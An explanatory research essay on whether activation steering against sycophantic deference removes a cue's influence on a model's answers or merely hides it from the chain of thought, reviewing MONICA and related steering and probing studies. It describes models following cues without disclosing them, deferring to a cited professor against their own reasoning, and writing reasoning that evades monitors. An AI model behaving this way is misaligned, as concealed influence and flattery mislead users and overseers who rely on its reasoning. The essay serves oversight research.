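# Does steering a language model against verbalized deference remove a cue's influence or only hide it?

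## What removal and concealment mean, and how to tell them apart

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to go along with opinions in the prompt, which researchers call sycophancy. If a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds that a professor thinks the answer is B, a model that would otherwise pick C will sometimes pick B. Before answering, it may write in its reasoning that the professor is probably right. Developers can collect such sentences, work out how they differ inside the model from ordinary reasoning, and push the model away from that pattern while it runs. *MONICA* (2025) describes one such system, which monitors the reasoning for sycophancy as the model writes and corrects for it.

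Steering against deference should make deferential sentences rarer, which could reflect either removal or concealment. Removal means the professor's opinion no longer affects the answer. Concealment means the opinion affects the answer as much as before, but the reasoning no longer mentions it. No single experiment seems to have run the full test needed to tell the two apart for this kind of intervention. The evidence therefore has to be combined from several experiments, which are comparable only if the same quantities are taken from each.

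### A question with a cue in it

Most of the experiments share a design. A researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question with a known answer, then asks it again with added text that points to one option without being evidence for it. This text is the cue (many papers say "hint"), and the option it points to, usually a wrong one, is the cued option. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used a typical wording: "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) also used a professor cue, along with a block of metadata, a hint for gaming the grader and an improper insider tip.

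Cue following, which means giving the cued option when the cue is present, is common enough to matter. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Google's open model Gemma-3 12B answered 81% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge. Its accuracy fell to 65% when the professor endorsed a wrong option. The stronger Qwen-3.5 9B fell only from 94% to 89%. Across the twelve reasoning models in *Lie to Me* (2026), various cues moved the answer to the cued option in 20% to 45% of cases, depending on the model.

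Before answering, a present-day model usually writes out some reasoning, its chain of thought. The cue may turn up there, or it may not.

### Why developers read the reasoning

Developers read a model's chain of thought largely because it is the only part of the process between prompt and answer that is in plain language. The rest consists of large arrays of numbers that are hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

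*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for monitoring the reasoning a model writes out. In the paper, a monitor is an automated system that reads this reasoning and flags suspicious passages, so that the developer can block the response, replace it or look more closely. This has worked in practice because misbehaving models have often written what they were doing, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack".

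Models write out their reasoning partly because some tasks require it. In the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, the computation for each token (a word or part of a word) runs upward through a fixed stack of layers. To carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write it down as text and read it again. A long enough series of steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought. Models also often write out their reasoning when the task does not require it.

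A model doesn't need written reasoning to defer to a professor, because the letter B is already in the prompt and copying it takes no working memory. If the model mentions the professor in its reasoning, it does so out of propensity. Steering the model's internals might well change its habit of mentioning the professor while it keeps copying the answer.

Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given behaviour from what the observer can see. Heavier training on results alone may let the reasoning drift away from readable English, and future architectures may reason without words. Their most relevant worry here is that developers who shape the reasoning text directly could make it a poorer reflection of how the model reaches its decisions, though they grant that this could also make models reason more safely. Steering against deferential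 sentences raises the same two possibilities, without any training.

The concern is practical because OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, lists monitoring of "full trajectories including chains of thought" among the company's internal protections. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

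When a cue influences an answer, leaving it out of the reasoning is worse for the person or program reading that reasoning than mentioning it. A reader who sees "the professor favours B, and I will go with that" can discount the answer or ask again without mentioning the professor. If the reasoning contains only a fluent argument for B, the reader will mistake the professor's repeated opinion for an independent one. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that omits the relevant information, which is what concealment does, from reasoning that states it illegibly and from monitors that misread a clear statement. A better monitor can still find the cue in the prompt, but the reasoning gives it little evidence of which answers the cue changed.

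### How a steering vector works

The push acts on the model's activations. At each layer, for each token, the model computes a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers that later layers use as their input. To steer against deference, a developer first gathers a contrast set: a group of texts in which the model goes along with the user or an authority, and a group in which it does not. The developer runs the model over both groups, averages the activations of each at a chosen layer, and subtracts:

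v = (mean activation, deferential texts) − (mean activation, independent texts)

The result v is the steering vector. While the model writes a new answer, the developer replaces each activation h at that layer with

h − αv

where the number α sets the strength of the push. A plus sign in place of the minus would push toward deference.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the common ways to make and apply steering vectors. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token position, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position as the model generates text. Nguyen and colleagues averaged activations over whole responses, scaled the vector to length one and tried steering strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. Their vector pointed toward mentioning the cue, which is the opposite of the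 aim here, but the arithmetic is the same.

An average difference picks up everything that separates the two groups of texts. Deferential passages involve a decision to go along with somebody, but they also contain words like "professor" and "trust", and perhaps a more modest tone. The vector v mixes all of these in proportions that nobody chose. Subtracting v may remove the cue's influence if v mostly represents the decision. If v mostly represents the wording, the model will more likely still defer, but in other words or without saying so. Subtraction also doesn't by itself delete the information about the cue from the activations, so later layers may still use it.

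A steering vector can pass its test by moving a model toward an answer letter rather than toward what the letter stands for, as Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) show in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* They built vectors from questions about social norms in which option A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". Then they shuffled which letter stood for which label and kept the vectors fixed. Under all five new assignments, the vectors moved the models' scores more toward the old letter than toward the intended meaning. In one assignment, the shift toward the old letters was 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, while the shift toward the meaning was −0.33, or slightly away from it. On a different dataset of moral judgements, the shift toward the meaning was larger, so vectors don't always follow the letters.

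### Measuring the cue's influence and its mention

A count of deferential sentences cannot separate removal from concealment, since both reduce it. One has to measure what the cue does to the answer, and separately whether the reasoning mentions it. For the answer, the natural measure is the cue effect:

E = P(cued option | cue, steering) − P(cued option | no cue, steering)

The cue's influence on the steered model is the rate at which that model picks the cued option when the cue is present, minus the rate at which it picks the same option when the cue is absent. For the unsteered model, one measures both rates without steering.

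The second term has to be measured on the steered model, because steering can change how the model answers even without a cue. Experimenters are tempted to skip this measurement because they already know how the unsteered model answers. Suppose that steering favours certain letters, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, and that without the cue the steered model picks the cued option on 25% of questions, compared with 10% for the unsteered model. If the steered model picks that option on 30% of questions with the cue, the cue effect is 5 percentage points, but using the unsteered model's rate would make it look like 20. If steering instead lowers the rate without the cue, the same mistake can hide a surviving influence.

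Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, formally state the requirement that the two conditions differ only in the thing under test, with the model, sampling settings and scoring held fixed. Some designs make the problem easy to overlook. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, choose the cued option at random from those the model did not pick on the plain question, so the unsteered model's no-cue rate is zero by construction. Anyone adding steering to this design would need to ask the plain question again, because steering may change the plain answer.

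The reasoning is measured by acknowledgment, a statement in the chain of thought that mentions the cue. Studies differ on what counts. Nguyen and colleagues accept any mention. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, require the text to refer to the cue as a consideration in the reasoning, and Chua and Evans ask whether the model describes how the cue influenced its answer. The steering targets verbalized deference, which is a statement that the model is going along with the user or an authority. A sentence such as "the professor says B, but the dates do not fit" acknowledges the cue without deferring to it. Steering could in principle remove the deferential sentences and leave plain mentions, in which case a reader would lose much less information than if both disappeared.

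Hidden cue following occurs when a model follows a cue without acknowledging it. Its rate can be calculated as a share of all answers or as a share of cue-following answers. The first rate measures how much cue following a reader would miss, while the second measures how often the reasoning fails to acknowledge the cue when the model has picked the cued option. Nguyen and colleagues report the second rate, which can move in the opposite direction from the first.

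### Four ways the steering could turn out

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions twice, once without a cue and once with a cue that points to a wrong option. Before steering, it picks that option on 100 questions without the cue and 500 with it, so the cue effect is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Its reasoning acknowledges the cue in 300 of those 500 answers (60%). The other 200 count as hidden, which is 20% of all answers given with the cue and 40% of the cue-following ones.

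Suppose a developer now steers the model against deferential sentences. In the table, we assume that the steered model still picks the cued option 100 times when the cue is absent. For removal and general contrariness, we also assume that acknowledgment stays at 60%.

| Invented outcome | Cued choices with the cue | Cue effect | Acknowledged | Hidden | Hidden, share of all answers | Hidden, share of cue-following answers |
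|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 500 | 0.40 | 300 | 200 | 20% | 40% |
| Removal | 120 | 0.02 | 72 | 48 | 4.8% | 40% |
| Concealment | 500 | 0.40 | 25 | 475 | 47.5% | 95% |
| Mixture | 300 | 0.20 | 30 | 270 | 27% | 90% |
| General contrariness | 120 | 0.02 | 72 | 48 | 4.8% | 40% |

The number of cue-following answers that acknowledge the cue falls from 300 to 72 under removal and to 25 under concealment. A developer who looked only at this count would report success in both cases, and more success for concealment. But a reader who double-checks every answer whose reasoning mentions the cue would miss 200 of the 500 cue-following answers before steering, 48 after removal, and 475 after concealment.

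In the mixture, the model follows the cue 300 times instead of 500, while the hidden cases rise from 200 to 270. This lets through 200 fewer wrong answers if nobody reads the reasoning, but 70 more if someone checks every case where the model acknowledges the cue. The cue's effect can therefore fall and still leave people who rely on the reasoning worse off.

The hidden share of cue-following answers can be misleading when few such answers remain. Of the 120 cued choices after removal, about 100 would have occurred anyway, and reasoning that the cue did not affect need not mention it. If only 12 of the 120 acknowledged the cue, the hidden share would be 90%, the same as in the mixture, even though the cue had almost no influence left.

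General contrariness matches removal in every column. The model has picked up a bias against agreeing that happens to cancel the effect of a wrong suggestion, rather than learning to ignore the cue. (A stronger bias would take the cued choices below 100 and make the cue effect negative, which would distinguish it from removal.) Telling the two apart requires questions on which the user is right. Suppose the model gets 650 of 1,000 such questions right with no cue, steered or not, and 800 right when it is unsteered and sees the correct suggestion. A steered model that ignores the suggestion should get 650, while a contrary one might get 550. Both scores are below 800, so the steered model's score with the cue should be compared with its own score without one. Even clean removal loses the 150 right answers that came from listening to the user.

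### What the measure misses

Choosing the cued option is a proxy for being influenced by the cue, and Nguyen and colleagues name two ways it can fail. One is that a model can pick that option for reasons unrelated to the cue. They argue that this is rare, because the cued option made up 76% to 87% of all wrong answers in their unsteered and steered runs, whereas ordinary mistakes on a four-option question would fall on it about a third of the time. The pooled figure slightly overstates the evidence, since some of their questions had only two options and therefore only one possible wrong answer. On the four-option questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the share for the two Gemma models was still roughly 80%.

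This also affects how acknowledgment rates should be read. In the invented example, at least 400 of the 500 cued answers before steering must be due to the cue, and the other 100 may not be. Fu and colleagues calculate the range of possible acknowledgment rates among the answers the cue caused. They state the result for repeated runs of a single question, but the same counting works here. If all 300 acknowledgments belong to the 400 caused answers, the reasoning mentions the cue in 75% of them. If 100 of the acknowledgments belong to answers that would have been the same without the cue, the rate is 200 out of 400, or 50%. The observed 60% is therefore consistent with any rate from 50% to 75% among the caused answers. After concealment the range is 0% to about 6%, so the verdict holds. After removal it is 0% to 100%, because too few caused answers remain to determine how often the reasoning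 acknowledges the cue in them.

A cue can also influence a model that does not choose the cued option. It may make the model switch from the right answer to a third option, which the cue effect as defined does not count, or make it less sure of its answer, which a single run per question cannot show. Asking each question many times and comparing the full distribution of answers partly addresses both problems. *Thought Branches* (2025) takes this approach and considers, among other possibilities, that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up mostly without being mentioned.

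A model may also leave a cue unmentioned for more than one reason. Zaman and Srivastava found that a cue can affect the answer partly through written reasoning that never names it, for instance by shifting the argument toward the cued option. They conclude that a missing mention does not prove the reasoning unfaithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which the text reflects what produced the answer. That seems right, but a reader still can't learn from such reasoning whether the professor influenced the answer. Hidden cue following measures this undisclosed influence.

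### Controls for a full test

Pushing a model's activations in any direction disturbs the model. On a different task, judging whether computer code has security flaws, Li and colleagues found that neutralising the direction they were studying changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Five random directions each changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. A full test of steering against deference therefore needs random vectors of the same length as v, applied at the same layer and strength. If those reduce cue following just as much, the contrast set contributed nothing to the effect.

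The test also needs correct cues. In a simple version, *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) takes 1,000 questions that the model first got wrong, adds a hesitant user who names the right answer, and counts how often the model accepts the correction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) adds a comparison between the user and an outside source that the prompt describes as reliable. Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the more credible source made the same suggestion, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 seems much more independent of the user, but it also failed to adopt most of the credible source's suggestions, and some of those revisions would have been warranted.

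Interventions can produce the same trade-off. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods that reduce yielding to unsupported pressure often reduce warranted updates too. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a standard steering vector lowered agreement with true statements as well as false ones.

Strong steering can also make a model repeat itself or write nonsense. Such text doesn't mention the professor, so it can be mistaken for silence about the cue, and if it contains no readable answer, it can be mistaken for resistance to the cue. Nguyen and colleagues dropped questions on which the unsteered model's cued response was incoherent, and measured how much steering increased the rate of incoherence (2 to 3 percentage points on average). Discarding incoherent outputs only from the steered runs would mean comparing steered and unsteered results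 on different sets of questions. It is safer to report the failures in every condition and compare only questions with coherent responses in all of them.

Finally, each study needs a way to decide which texts acknowledge the cue. A keyword search would count texts that mention the professor only in a closing check that had no bearing on the answer, so most studies use another language model as the judge. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge with their own manual labels and found 80% agreement; Nguyen and colleagues relied on one judge without such a check. If a judge mislabelled 20% of the texts that acknowledge the cue and 20% of those that don't, the drop from 60% to 5% acknowledgment in the concealment case would be measured as a drop from 56% to 23%, which understates the concealment. Steering may also change the model's wording, for example from "the professor" to "the suggested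 option", so that the judge misses mentions it used to catch. The manual check therefore has to include steered texts, and the labeller must not know which texts were steered.

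## MONICA, an intervention built from sentences of deference

MONICA, which Hu, Yang and colleagues described in November 2025, comes closest to the intervention in question. It scores a model's reasoning for deference as the model writes, and pushes the activations away from deference before the model reaches its answer. The work later appeared at ICML as *Real-Time Monitoring and Calibration of Chain-of-Thought Sycophancy in Large Reasoning Models*. Hu and colleagues conclude that MONICA reduces sycophancy in both the reasoning and the final answers, but they measured this by the models' answers, not by whether the reasoning mentioned the cue.

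### From deferential sentences to a steering vector

Hu and colleagues started with 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They paired each question with each of four types of cue, making 2,000 prompts, and had Qwen3-4B answer them. They sorted the responses by whether the answer matched the wrong option in the cue. GPT-4o then split each response into early, middle and concluding reasoning and extracted the sycophantic or independent patterns from each stage. In a typical sycophantic pattern, the model writes that the user says C and then goes with C. After a manual check for duplicates and quality, they had 2,000 sycophantic and 2,000 independent samples.

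Hu and colleagues extracted sentences because whole responses were hard to tell apart. In their plots of Qwen3-4B's activations at five layers, the extracted patterns separated much more clearly than full responses did. Some of that separation may come from differences in vocabulary. The training set also probably contains little of the behaviour that concealment would produce, because a response that adopts the cued option without mentioning the cue has few deferential sentences to extract.

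MONICA uses the samples to train a steering vector and a linear probe, a small classifier that detects a property from activations. As the model writes, MONICA averages the activations of the last five tokens and feeds them to the probe, which outputs a "sycophantic drift score". When the highest drift score passes 0.5, MONICA applies the steering vector more strongly. Reasoning that argues for the cued option without sounding deferential may never reach that threshold.

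MONICA is meant to suppress sycophancy, so it effectively subtracts the vector v defined earlier, however one writes the formula. The direction in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also points toward sycophancy, so a positive coefficient should increase sycophancy.

A harder push does not always reduce sycophancy, although raising the strength with the score relies on it doing so. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested four existing ways of controlling sycophancy, and for three of them a higher setting often reversed the intended effect. With Contrastive Activation Addition on Google's Gemma, honest answers became more common at moderate strength, collapsed at higher strength and partly recovered at the maximum.

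### What the tests counted

The tests covered three reasoning models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to reason like DeepSeek's larger R1. Hu and colleagues used four types of cue:

- **User suggestion:** the user's own guess, or a remark that a Stanford professor favours an option.
- **Metadata:** a block of data about the question that includes an answer.
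- **Unauthorized access:** a fake security alert that reveals an answer the reader should not have.
- **Validation function:** a few lines of code that accept only one letter as correct.

Of the four cue types, only the user suggestion involves deferring to a person. The other three look more like a leaked answer key, and a model may follow them for different reasons. The training data used the same four types, so the tests measure how well MONICA generalizes to new questions, but not to new kinds of cue.

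The questions came from AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA and MMLU. Of MMLU's 57 subjects, Hu and colleagues used only moral scenarios, in which the model reads two short stories and decides which describe something clearly wrong. "MMLU" below refers to these roughly 900 questions about ordinary moral judgement.

They report four metrics:

- **Resistance rate:** the share of all answers that are correct when the cue is present.
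- **Sycophantic rate:** the share of all answers that match the cued option, which is cue following.
- **Persistent ratio:** of the questions the untreated model answers correctly without a cue, the share that the treated model still answers correctly with one.
- **Mislead rate:** of those same questions, the share on which the treated model gives the cued option.

None of these measures uses the treated model's answers without a cue. The persistent ratio and the mislead rate use no-cue answers, but only from the untreated model. Readers therefore can't calculate the cue's effect under MONICA.

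### Better answers, with much cue following left

The table gives results for MMLU. The two columns of correct answers are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The cue-following columns are averages over the three models.

| Cue | Correct, untreated | Correct, with MONICA | Cue following, with MONICA | Cue following, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 41.6% | 42.3% | 55.5% | 46.7% |
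| Unauthorized access | 31.2% | 37.2% | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| User suggestion | 38.1% | 43.6% | 34.2% | 33.8% |
| Validation function | 46.3% | 47.9% | 16.3% | 18.5% |

The DeepSeek model gave more correct answers with MONICA under all four cues. For metadata, the gain is about six questions out of 900, which could easily be chance, since the models sample their words at random. The gain for the validation function is not much more convincing. The gains of 6.0 points for unauthorized access and 5.5 points for user suggestion are harder to attribute to chance. If MONICA only hid the cues' influence, the answers would stay the same, so these two gains are evidence against that explanation.

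With MONICA, the three models still gave the cued option in more than half of their answers under the metadata and unauthorized-access cues, and in about a third when the user made a suggestion. The results table leaves out untreated models, so it doesn't show how far cue following fell. It compares MONICA with four alternatives: a majority vote over five responses, a self-criticism prompt (draft, criticise, revise), fine-tuning, and steering with persona vectors, which represent character traits as directions in activation space. The self-criticism prompt left less cue following than MONICA for every cue except the validation function, but it led to fewer correct answers under user suggestions (37.9% against 42.7%, averaged over models).

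A model can give more correct answers even if the cue's influence hasn't weakened. On AIME with a user suggestion, MONICA had the highest share of correct answers of the five methods, at 43.8%, but also followed the cue most often, at 13.7%. Majority voting got 33.3% right and followed the cue in 4.6% of cases. That leaves 62% of outputs for majority voting and 43% for MONICA that were neither correct nor cued. A model guessing at random among four options would pick one of the two that are neither correct nor cued only half the time, so many of majority voting's outputs probably had no readable answer. MONICA's lead on AIME may mostly come from more of its responses reaching an answer. Without a count of unreadable outputs for each condition, one can't rule out that something similar contributed to the gains on MMLU.

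Hu and colleagues also tested their two main design choices on the DeepSeek model. The full system gave more correct answers than the steering vector without the monitor, and a vector built from the extracted sentences did better than one built from whole responses. But the whole responses came from a different dataset, the one released with persona vectors, so the two vectors differ in the source of their text as well as its length.

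### Evidence from the reasoning

To assess the reasoning stage, Hu and colleagues extracted an answer from each chain of thought and counted how often it was correct. On MMLU with the DeepSeek model, this rate rose by one or two points under three cues and fell from 18.5% to 17.3% under unauthorized access, the cue with the largest gain in final answers. These changes are small, and the measure does not count mentions of the cue. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports how often the model acknowledged the cue.

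The appendix contains two worked cases. In one, a professor favours C on a question about smuggling drugs into a prison. In a long stretch of reasoning, the untreated Qwen3-4B concludes that the answer should be B, considers reasons why selling drugs to prisoners might not be wrong, and finally writes "I think I should box C as per the professor". A reader of this reasoning could see that the model had deferred to the professor.

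The other case compares responses with and without MONICA. The metadata lists D as the answer to a question about feeding ducks and neglecting a paralysed aunt. Without MONICA, the model cites the metadata as grounds for excusing the neglect and answers D. With MONICA, it gives the correct answer, C, and notes that the metadata lists D but may be mistaken. The steering removed the deference and the cue's influence on the answer but left the mention of the cue, which is the best outcome for a reader. Hu and colleagues chose this one example to illustrate their method, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

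*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) gives some reason to expect that other responses went differently. Duszenko looked for the sentences that commit the same DeepSeek model to a user's wrong answer. Duszenko had the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence in a response and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as a "sycophantic anchor" if it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. Only 22% of these anchors were deferred agreement, in which the model treats the user's suggestion as a constraint. The largest group, at 41%, was false rationalisation, in which the model gives plausible but wrong reasoning for the user's option. In another 18%, the model expressed confusion and then settled on the wrong answer.

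These shares are rough. Duszenko counted 1,462 anchors in 101 sycophantic responses, or about 14 each, which is a lot given that each anchor has to cut accuracy by 50 points. A language model also sorted them into categories. Still, if deference makes up about a quarter of the anchors, a vector built from deferential sentences targets the part of the process that readers can already see. Steering against it might also weaken the rationalisations, if both come from the same decision to agree, or it might leave them in place and remove the sentences that made them easy to notice.

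Other evidence favours MONICA's approach of acting on the reasoning. Duszenko trained probes to recognise sycophantic anchors in the DeepSeek model. They were close to chance at the end of the prompt (55%) and reached 73% at the anchor, which suggests that much of the commitment forms as the model writes. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that also process images, found that sycophancy in the reasoning and in the answer usually moves together. Putting back the reasoning a model had written without pressure made most of the sycophantic answers on a reasoning-heavy task correct again. An intervention that really changes the reasoning can therefore change the answer too.

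### Why a low probe score would prove little

MONICA produces a drift score throughout the response. The probe and the steering vector come from the same sentences, so steering lowers the score more or less automatically, and a lower score is weak evidence that the model has stopped deferring. Hu and colleagues rightly base their case on the model's answers instead.

A linear probe computes w·h + b from an activation h, where w and b are numbers it learned in training, and a higher result means more deference. After steering, the result is

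w·(h − αv) + b = (w·h + b) − α(w·v)

If v is the difference between the average deferential and the average independent activation, then w·v is the difference between the probe's average scores for the two groups. A probe that scores deferential text higher will normally have a positive w·v, so subtracting αv lowers the score by α(w·v), whatever the model does next. If the score is 2 before steering, which corresponds to an 88% probability that the text is deferential, and α(w·v) is 3, the score falls to −1, or 27%. The developer could have calculated this without running the model any further. In MONICA, the probe also reads from layers that the vector steers. For the DeepSeek model, MONICA monitors layers 21 to 23 and steers layers 21 to 26.

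Information about the cue may survive MONICA's steering. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives the example of a model that stores the same fact in two coordinates. Deleting the first coordinate makes a probe that reads it fail, but a new probe and the rest of the model can still get the fact from the second. In experiments on small sequence models, Jiang deleted the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. MONICA only shifts activations along its vector, which is milder than deleting a direction.

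MONICA's probe may also rely partly on something other than deference. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use features that merely accompany a concept, even if the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. In MONICA's training sentences, deference often comes with words such as "user" and "professor". A probe that had learned partly from such words would give a low score to a model that still deferred but no longer wrote them. Duszenko's probe on the DeepSeek model's activations identified sycophantic anchors with 92% accuracy, compared with 77% for a classifier that used only word frequencies, which suggests that a probe on this model can detect more than vocabulary. But Duszenko labelled sentences by their effect on the answer, whereas MONICA's labels depend on how the sentences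 read.

A probe can even score well on its training data without having learned anything useful for new questions. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tried to predict from a model's activations whether it would give up a correct answer under pushback. For Llama-3.2-1B, the probe scored 0.71 on its training data but 0.55 on questions it had not seen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score on unseen questions was no better than that of probes trained on shuffled labels.

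A more useful check would train a new probe on sentences from other questions and other cues, then apply it to the outputs before and after steering. Ideally, it would use both a fixed probe and one retrained for each condition, because a retrained probe alone can't show whether the activations changed or only the probe did. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), both kinds of probe scored perfectly on one set of trials, but on another the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the retrained probe scored 0.080.

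### The missing measurement

No independent replication of MONICA's results seems to have appeared. The most useful next step would not require a new method, though, only labels on the responses that Hu and colleagues have already generated. For every answer that gives the cued option, with and without MONICA, a judge would record whether the reasoning mentions the cue and, separately, whether it defers to it. If F is the rate of cue following and a is the share of those answers that acknowledge the cue, then hidden cue following as a share of all answers is

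H = F × (1 − a)

With MONICA, F is 34.2% for user suggestions on MMLU. Suppose the untreated models followed the suggestion 40% of the time and acknowledged it in 60% of those cases (both figures are invented), so that H was 16%. If acknowledgment stayed at 60% under MONICA, H would fall to 13.7%. If it dropped to 30%, H would rise to 23.9%, as in the mixed outcome described earlier. H would exceed 16% if acknowledgment fell below about 53%, so a fairly small drop would leave readers of the reasoning worse off.

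Nguyen and colleagues made this kind of measurement for their own steering vectors. Under steering, the rate of hidden cue following ranged from about 0.19 to 0.77 depending on the cue, so an average over MONICA's four cues could obscure opposite results for a professor's opinion and a block of metadata.

The labels would show whether MONICA leaves more or less cue following hidden. Measuring how much of the cue's influence it removes would also require running it on the same questions without cues. The same uncertainty applies to a later steering paper, *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), which reduced sycophancy in all 30 configurations it tested. In one of them, Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 57.0% to 25.3%, and the paper's three best models all ended at around 25%. The paper takes this convergence as a sign that steering had largely suppressed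 deference to authority. That may be right, but confirming it would require the steered models' no-cue rate.

MONICA's gains also need to be compared with those from a vector built from shuffled labels, one of the controls in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), in addition to the random vectors described earlier. This control would mix the deferential and independent sentences before computing the vector and keep everything else the same. If the shuffled vector also raised accuracy by five or six points, MONICA's gain would have little to do with deference.

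## Sycophancy vectors and the difference between less deference and less agreement

MONICA's steering vector comes from sentences in which a model defers. Most sycophancy vectors instead come from comparing answers that agree with the user to answers that disagree. Such a vector could represent the influence of the user's view, agreement of any kind, or the wording of agreement. Developers want to subtract only the influence of the user's view, since subtracting agreement in general would make the model contrary and subtracting the wording might only hide its deference.

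### Vectors from a single letter

The standard recipe comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. (Later papers often cite it as Rimsky et al., 2024, after the name Panickssery used when it appeared at the ACL conference.) They took questions in which a user states an opinion and offers two possible answers, and made two copies of each. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that matches the user's opinion, the other with the other letter. The vector is

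v = mean over questions of [a(question, matching letter) − a(question, other letter)]

where a is the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer. The question is the same in both copies, so what the activations share cancels. If the matching answer is A about as often as B, the letter cancels too. No apologies or compliments are left for the vector to pick up, but it may still pick up agreement in general. If the options are "Agree" and "Disagree", for example, and the matching answer is usually "Agree", the average will contain a tendency to answer "Agree" to anything.

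A steering vector built from single answer letters can also change free-form answers. Panickssery and colleagues noticed that a model given the letter of the sycophantic answer then writes reasons for the user's view, even where it would normally disagree. Without steering, Llama 2 7B's free-form answers had little sycophancy to remove, with GPT-4 rating them 0.58 on a ten-point scale. Subtracting the vector lowered the rating to 0.26, and adding it raised the rating to 1.26. On two-option questions, the larger 13B model gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added, so both adding and subtracting the vector lowered the probability. These tests cover both answers and wording, but the models wrote no reasoning before answering.

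Subtracting the sycophancy vector also lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.58 on MMLU questions cut down to two options. Panickssery and colleagues consider this minor, but guessing would score 0.50, so the model lost over a third of its margin above chance. Five of their six other vectors also lowered the probability when subtracted, by 0.02 to 0.06, which suggests that the drop reflects a general disturbance to the model more than anything specific to sycophancy.

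Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) still used letter pairs in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They extracted vectors from 450 pairs in each of three open models, checked that the vectors could steer sycophancy up and down, and then used them to search the models' training data for sycophantic text.

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are built from whole responses. An automated pipeline generates contrasting responses from a description of a trait and filters them, as *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) explains. The usual version then averages the activations over all the tokens of each response, so the vector can reflect phrases of flattery and agreement that letter pairs leave out.

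### Agreement with true statements falls too

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, by Matthew Buchan, tests how a vector derived from agreement affects agreement that the model should keep. For each of 25 topics, a user states one position and, in a separate conversation, the opposite one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct must answer YES or NO and then explain. Buchan computed the vector from activations just before the model starts to write, so the words of its reply could not have directly affected it. The score counts only the YES or NO, which comes before any explanation, so there is no prior reasoning to inspect.

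Before steering, the model agreed with the user 93% of the time on matters of taste, agreeing both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Steering cut that agreement by 89%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, started at 96% and fell by 14%. A vector that represented only deference should not have affected agreement with true statements, and one that represented only the difference between YES and NO should have lowered both kinds of agreement about equally. Buchan concludes that the vector represents agreement in general, and that some kinds of agreement are easier to reduce than others. With a random vector, the changes in the two kinds of agreement differed by only 7 points, compared with 75 for the real one.

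The fall in agreement on matters of taste is ambiguous. Suppose answering NO to "cats are better than dogs" means preferring dogs. When the user switches from praising dogs to praising cats, the unsteered model's rate of siding with cats rises from about 7% to 93%. After steering, the same switch lowers the rate from about 90% to 10%. On this reading, the user's opinion influences the model almost as much as before, though in the opposite direction, so steering has made the model generally contrary. But NO might also mean that neither animal is better, in which case steering removed the user's influence. The explanations that follow the YES or NO could show which reading is right.

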